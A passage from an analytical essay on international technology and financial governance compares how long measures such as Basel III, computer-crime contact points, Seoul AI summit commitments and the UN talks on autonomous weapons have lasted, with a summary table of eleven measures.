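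Comparing two measures from the same venue helps separate the venue's influence from the burden each measure imposes. The Basel Committee had much the same members and the same system of grades for its 2010 and 2017 rules, but the United States, Britain and the EU have all put off some or all of the later ones, which cost particular large banks more. At Seoul, the same companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to stop if they could not control a risk. The first promise, which asks less of them, has held up much better.

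### Whether the drafters can apply the rule

Anne-Marie Slaughter, an American legal scholar, argued in *A New World Order* (2004) that much international government happens through networks of regulators, judges and other officials who deal directly with their foreign counterparts. They can use their existing powers to carry out what they agree, without waiting for a treaty. If she is right, a group's measures should last when its members control what those measures cover.

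In most of these cases, measures lasted when the people who wrote them could also apply them. Bank supervisors and the experts who created the computer crime contact points could do so, while the Global Partnership's professors and most drafters of the UN's cyber norms could not. AI testing institutes are in between, because they can change their own test settings, and did, but most cannot make a company change its model.

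The legal scholar Pierre-Hugues Verdier described the limits of networks of national regulators in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009). Regulators answer to their governments and legislatures and, to some extent, to the industries they supervise. They cooperate well when every country gains about equally. When an agreement would cost one country's firms more than another's, regulators defend their own country's interests, and the network cannot compensate or compel anyone.

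The last part of Basel III is close to a textbook case. American officials joined the 2025 pledge to apply it in full while the United States had no rule and no date. They may have been sincere, but the decision was not entirely theirs. In AI, the Network has kept to measurement, where nobody loses much. Its members have not tried to agree on what score should stop a release, so the Network has not yet faced the kind of question on which Verdier expected networks to fail.

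### Who dominates the market

A network of regulators may also succeed because a large country wants it to. In *The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001), the political scientist Beth Simmons argued that financial rules spread outwards from the dominant centres, above all the United States. How a rule spreads depends on whether other countries gain by copying it, and on whether the dominant centre suffers if they do not. Banks adopt a capital standard if investors trust the banks that meet it. A country that profits from money laundering gains by ignoring the rules against it, so the dominant centres have to apply pressure.

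This accounts for several cases that the other explanations do not. The rule on clearing derivatives took hold after the United States and the EU, which together had most of the market, passed laws. The final Basel III package stalled when the United States did. Even on the internet, a few very large carriers provide much of the protection against false routes.

Most of the strongest AI developers are in the United States, many of them in California, so a California law applies to them regardless of what any summit decides. The EU has few leading developers but many customers, which gives companies that want to sell there a reason to sign its code of practice. Some of the promises companies made at the Seoul summit became law in California and the EU.

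Market power helps explain who can make a rule last, but it explains much less about whether they will want to. The United States led the push for stricter financial regulation in 2009 and held back in 2025, though its share of the market was roughly the same. Market power also explains the Conficker group poorly, since its volunteers could not have forced a registry to do anything.

Drafting with a few countries and admitting others later has produced more exact texts than drafting with everyone. This advantage of small groups is easy to confuse with market power. Eight countries designed the contact points for computer crime, and dozens of others joined later. Central banks from about a dozen countries agreed on the first Basel capital rule, which spread well beyond them. The countries that joined late accepted a text they had not written. Governments in the Global South complain about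 the same problem in internet governance, and they have a point.

### What leaders start and officials finish

G20 leaders set a date for clearing derivatives, the leaders of the G7 and Russia asked for the study that led to the computer crime contact points, and the Bletchley summit commissioned a scientific report. Officials and scientists then did the work. On this view, a lasting measure needs leaders to open a subject, create a body or set a deadline, and then officials to work out the details.

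Several successes came about without a summit, however. Engineers wrote the check for false internet routes, and central bank governors set up the Basel Committee. The Federal Reserve arranged its dollar loans to other central banks before G20 leaders first met. The Conficker group worked without a mandate. The US government announced that it would give up its role in overseeing the internet's list of names, and later did so.

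In each of these cases, the people who wanted the change already had the power to make it. A central bank can lend dollars, and an engineer can configure a router. Leaders were more useful when nobody below them had that power, as with making a law on hedge funds or adding China to a committee.

A deadline set by leaders also needs someone responsible for meeting it. The ministers at Seoul set a date for thresholds but gave no body the job of drafting them, and the date passed. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping announced a channel for AI incidents, but neither has named the office that will respond. The companies that signed at Seoul could meet their deadline because each already had staff who could write a safety framework.

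Some of the success that this explanation attributes to leaders may be due to crises. Lehman Brothers, for example, collapsed two months before the Washington summit. After a disaster, officials write faster, parliaments pass bills they would otherwise have shelved, and leaders meet because voters are angry. Leaders' involvement and good measures would therefore appear together even if the leaders added little. The FSB's membership is the clearest case where leaders seem to have mattered, since the members of its predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, had gone nearly ten years without inviting the large emerging economies.

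### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Most of the successes of technical groups so far came on problems that suit them. The UN's talks on autonomous weapons, which find, select and attack targets without human intervention, are a harder test of the view that such groups do better than summits. The experts met for years with little publicity, and powerful states have a great deal to lose on this subject.

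The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties and five protocols, each covering a type of weapon. According to *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the parties decided in 2013 to hold informal meetings on the subject and created a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. The timeline lists 62 days of meetings between 2017 and 2023. The parties then gave the group ten more days a year until 2026, according to *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a ban. The coalition saw little chance of progress under that mandate, which again required consensus.

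The experts achieved little at first. They had agreed on eleven guiding principles by 2019. In 2021 they met for twenty days, more than in any other year, but adopted no substantive report. That December, the parties affirmed that nobody may use an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. Two years later the experts agreed on almost the same sentence. The laws of war already forbid using such a weapon, so the sentence created no new obligation.

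The group did better after that. In 2025, 39 parties and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2025) judged the chair's draft ready to serve as a basis for negotiations. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) thought the draft report captured much of the real agreement among governments but lacked critical elements. According to a UN (2026) transcript, the chair told a preparatory meeting that the experts had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. Magnus Løvold, who writes for Lex International, an organisation that favours a treaty, judged that the United States and Russia had weakened the report considerably before it was adopted.

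The review conference in November was to decide what came next. A group of seven countries wanted a draft protocol in 2027. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) described a slower plan by Peru's ambassador, with fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years. Løvold also noted that 163 countries had just voted for a UN resolution on the subject. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

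Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the text through the rest of the week:

| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" and "protocol" both in brackets, with weaker alternatives beside them |
| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
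| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The experts now have two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write this instrument. Governments will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward" and pointed out that consensus had ruled out more. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The parties have never before told the experts to write an instrument, which supports the president's view. But the mandate settles very little, because Russia and the United States can still refuse whatever the experts produce.

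### What the consensus rule explains

The consensus rule clearly mattered, but it did not force any state to block. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) explains that consensus in these talks means only that no state formally objects. A government can let a text through and record its reservations, as the United States did in July 2025 when it dissociated itself from four paragraphs of the UN's final report on cyber security. Russia and the United States could have done something similar in Geneva.

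Ebo and Prizeman, who work in the UN's disarmament office, also describe expert groups gradually becoming negotiators, partly because the official negotiating bodies are deadlocked. The members speak for governments, and a single expert's objection has sometimes blocked a report. The IETF can let a chair overrule a lone objector because nobody has to use its standards. Frustrated governments have started to move disarmament talks into the General Assembly, where they can vote. In 2025, 49 of the 63 proposals its disarmament committee adopted went to a vote.

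A drawback of voting is that states that lose the vote tend not to join the resulting agreement. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines wrote their own treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 1997, and supporters of a ban on cluster munitions did the same in 2008. The United States and Russia have not joined either treaty.

The forum's history suggests that the rule is only part of the problem. In 2006 the parties failed to agree on a protocol on anti-vehicle mines after five years of work, as an Austrian delegate complained in the UN record of that year's conference. Yet they had adopted a protocol on unexploded munitions under the same rule. More recently, Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks, reported that states had used procedural arguments to block substantive debate, including by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure.

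Every explanation based on interests and power would have predicted the result in Geneva. A country that gives up these weapons while its rivals keep them is worse off, and inspectors would struggle to tell from the outside whether software or a soldier chose a target. The texts that passed committed countries to very little. The diplomats did not command armies, and two of the strongest military powers were opposed. Because all these explanations predict the same result, the case cannot show which is right, but it is evidence against the simpler belief that low-profile expert groups succeed because they are low-profile and expert.

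A defender of the technical format could reasonably answer that the Geneva group was never really technical, since diplomats ran it and followed instructions. But that answer credits the members and their powers rather than the format, which is Slaughter's explanation. Geneva also doesn't show that leaders would have done better. It suggests that the obstacle was in Moscow, which had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind, as the head of the Russian delegation reportedly said. A decision there could have changed that, but more meetings of experts could not.

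### Eleven measures side by side

The table gives ages as of December 2026. "Political change" means a change of government in a main participant, or a serious break between participants.

| Measure | Origin | Specific? | Adoption | Age | Survived political change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check on false internet routes | Engineers; no summit | Yes | Records cover 67% of routes; about 13% of tested networks protected | About 14 years | Yes; depends little on governments |
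| Contact points for computer crime | Leaders asked experts, who designed it | Yes | About 70 members by the mid-2010s | 29 years | Yes, including Russia's expulsion from the G8 |
| Central clearing of derivatives | G20 leaders; officials defined the terms | Mostly | Largely complete, but late | 17 years | Yes |
| Basel III, 2010 rules | Supervisors; G20 leaders endorsed them | Yes | Most members, many late | 16 years | Yes |
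| Basel III, 2017 rules | Supervisors | Yes | Not in force in the US or Britain; partly postponed in the EU | 9 years | Not in the US so far |
| UN norms on cyber attacks | Government experts; G20 leaders endorsed them | Mostly no | All UN members accept them; frequent violations | 11 years | The text has; conduct is poor |
| US-China pledge on commercial hacking | Two leaders | Partly | Kept for three years at most | Lapsed | No |
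| Principles on autonomous weapons | Government experts | No | Parties endorsed them; little to apply | 7 years | The text has |
| Company safety frameworks | Companies; then the Seoul summit | On publication | 12 of 20 signatories by March 2025 | 2 years | Yes, so far |
| Company promise to stop | Companies; then the Seoul summit | Partly | Four leading developers have weakened similar pledges | 2 years | No |
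| Joint tests of AI models | Leaders' statement; testing institutes | Yes | Three exercises, none published since July 2025 | 2 years | Yes, with narrower aims |

Measures with exact texts have generally lasted better, but exact texts also tend to come from people who can apply them, working on problems where there is little to gain from cheating. The table cannot show which of these three factors made the measures last. The five explanations, each either present or absent, allow 32 combinations, and eleven measures can cover at most eleven of them. Two of the measures come from the Basel Committee and two from Seoul, so there are fewer than eleven independent cases.

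The sample also favours public bodies and measures that lasted, because it includes only measures that left enough documents to study. It would miss a perfectly successful secret agreement between two intelligence services, or a working group that gave up after two meetings. The newest measures in the table have had little time to fail.

One good counterexample in a sample like this can still refute a general claim. Leaders can start something that lasts, as they did with derivatives, and experts can meet for a decade without writing a binding rule. The table can't provide a rate, such as the share of working groups that succeed. That would require a complete list of what each venue attempted, including abandoned drafts. The IETF archives its expired drafts, so a researcher could count them, but abandoned drafts of summit declarations mostly stay in the files of the governments that wrote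 them.
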